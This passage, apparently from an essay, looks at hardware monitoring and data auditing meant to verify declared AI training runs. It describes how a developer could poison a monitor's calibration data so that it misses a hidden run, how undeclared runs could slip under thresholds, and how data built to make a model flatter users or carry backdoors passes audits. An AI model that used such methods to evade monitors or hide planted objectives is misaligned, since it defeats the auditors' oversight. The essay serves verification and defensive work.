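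It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. Half an hour of inference without a false alarm is compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour, so this test is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur in a busy data centre.

An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. Training set it off, but so did tasks unrelated to AI and a run that calculated updates and discarded them all.

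The monitor is a model trained on data that a developer may be able to influence. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the hidden run that most resembled declared work, with no sign that anything was wrong. It still flagged ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. Kimpson advises auditors to witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the monitor with examples that are hard to tell from declared work.

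None of these studies covers the arithmetic case very well. They are about detecting training when the developer has declared inference, but in the arithmetic case the developer has declared training. A second training run beside it would load the chips in a similar way, and the rhythm that identifies training would be present with or without the second run. The auditor would have to detect more training than the developer had declared, which brings back the problem of measuring amounts.

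### What the 2025 proposals would check

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into a larger scheme. They describe six layers of checks, each meant to be able to catch violations without the others:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- power meters and similar sensors, together with partial replay on a trusted cluster
- protected channels for whistleblowers
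- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

The last three could help detect a second computation because the engineers who set it up would know about it, even if the meters missed it. They require little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and told each of them very little.

Scher and Thiergart aim more narrowly to show that known chips are not taking part in a large training run. Besides accounting and replay, they favour limiting the connections between groups of perhaps 128 chips. Chips that share a training run have to exchange far more data than chips that answer text requests, so slow connections would make a large run impractical whatever code the chips were running. An undeclared run the size of the arithmetic one would fit inside a single group. It would also be far below any threshold that governments have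 used. A former United States order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 24 million times as many as this run would use.

### Approved data in an approved run

Suppose the developer has two arithmetic files of the same length, one written by an ordinary model and the other by a model that flatters its users. The same script processes either file with the same number of operations in about the same time. Both runs are declared training, so any monitor that works as intended should pass both.

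The two power traces would differ slightly, since the energy an operation uses depends partly on the numbers involved. But an auditor with the file, the code and the starting weights can calculate those numbers exactly by replaying the run, while the meter gives only an imprecise total of them. If the auditor can't recognise the flattery in the exact numbers, the power trace won't help. Hardware measurements can show that the chips did the approved work and little else, but they can't reveal an objective that the approved work itself puts into the model.

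Scher and Thiergart want to limit the size of training runs. They mention that a trusted data centre could confirm which data a developer used, but they don't say how anyone would judge what a model would learn from that data.

Baker and colleagues do take it up, briefly. They warn that malicious data could install backdoors, conceal what task a model is learning, or contain messages that somebody has planted in a public dataset. They suggest four checks on data, and the evidence on subliminal learning since then has been hard on most of them:

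- **Looking for unusual token frequencies.** This would catch crude poisoning, but the signal in the number lists did not depend on frequencies alone.
- **Tracing the data to a legitimate source.** Examples that a developer has selected from a genuine public dataset would pass.
- **Having a capable model inspect the data.** This did not reliably reveal the trait in the number lists.
- **Measuring how well a trained model predicts the data.** This has held up best. SALVE, the method that recovers a teacher's hidden instructions, relies on the same kind of measurement, although it needs the right starting weights.

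They also propose checking for data that pushes any model in a chosen direction by seeing whether the gradients from different examples are suspiciously alike. A faint, consistent push would be hard to find this way. In the earlier example of data selection, the average lean was 0.02 units, so the average product of two examples' pulls is only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The auditor could look at the average gradient instead, but the declared task gives every useful dataset a large average gradient too.

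Baker and colleagues suggest securely storing developers' submissions so that auditors can re-examine them when better checks exist. A developer planning a violation that would bring no benefit for years would then have to worry about future tests as well as present ones.
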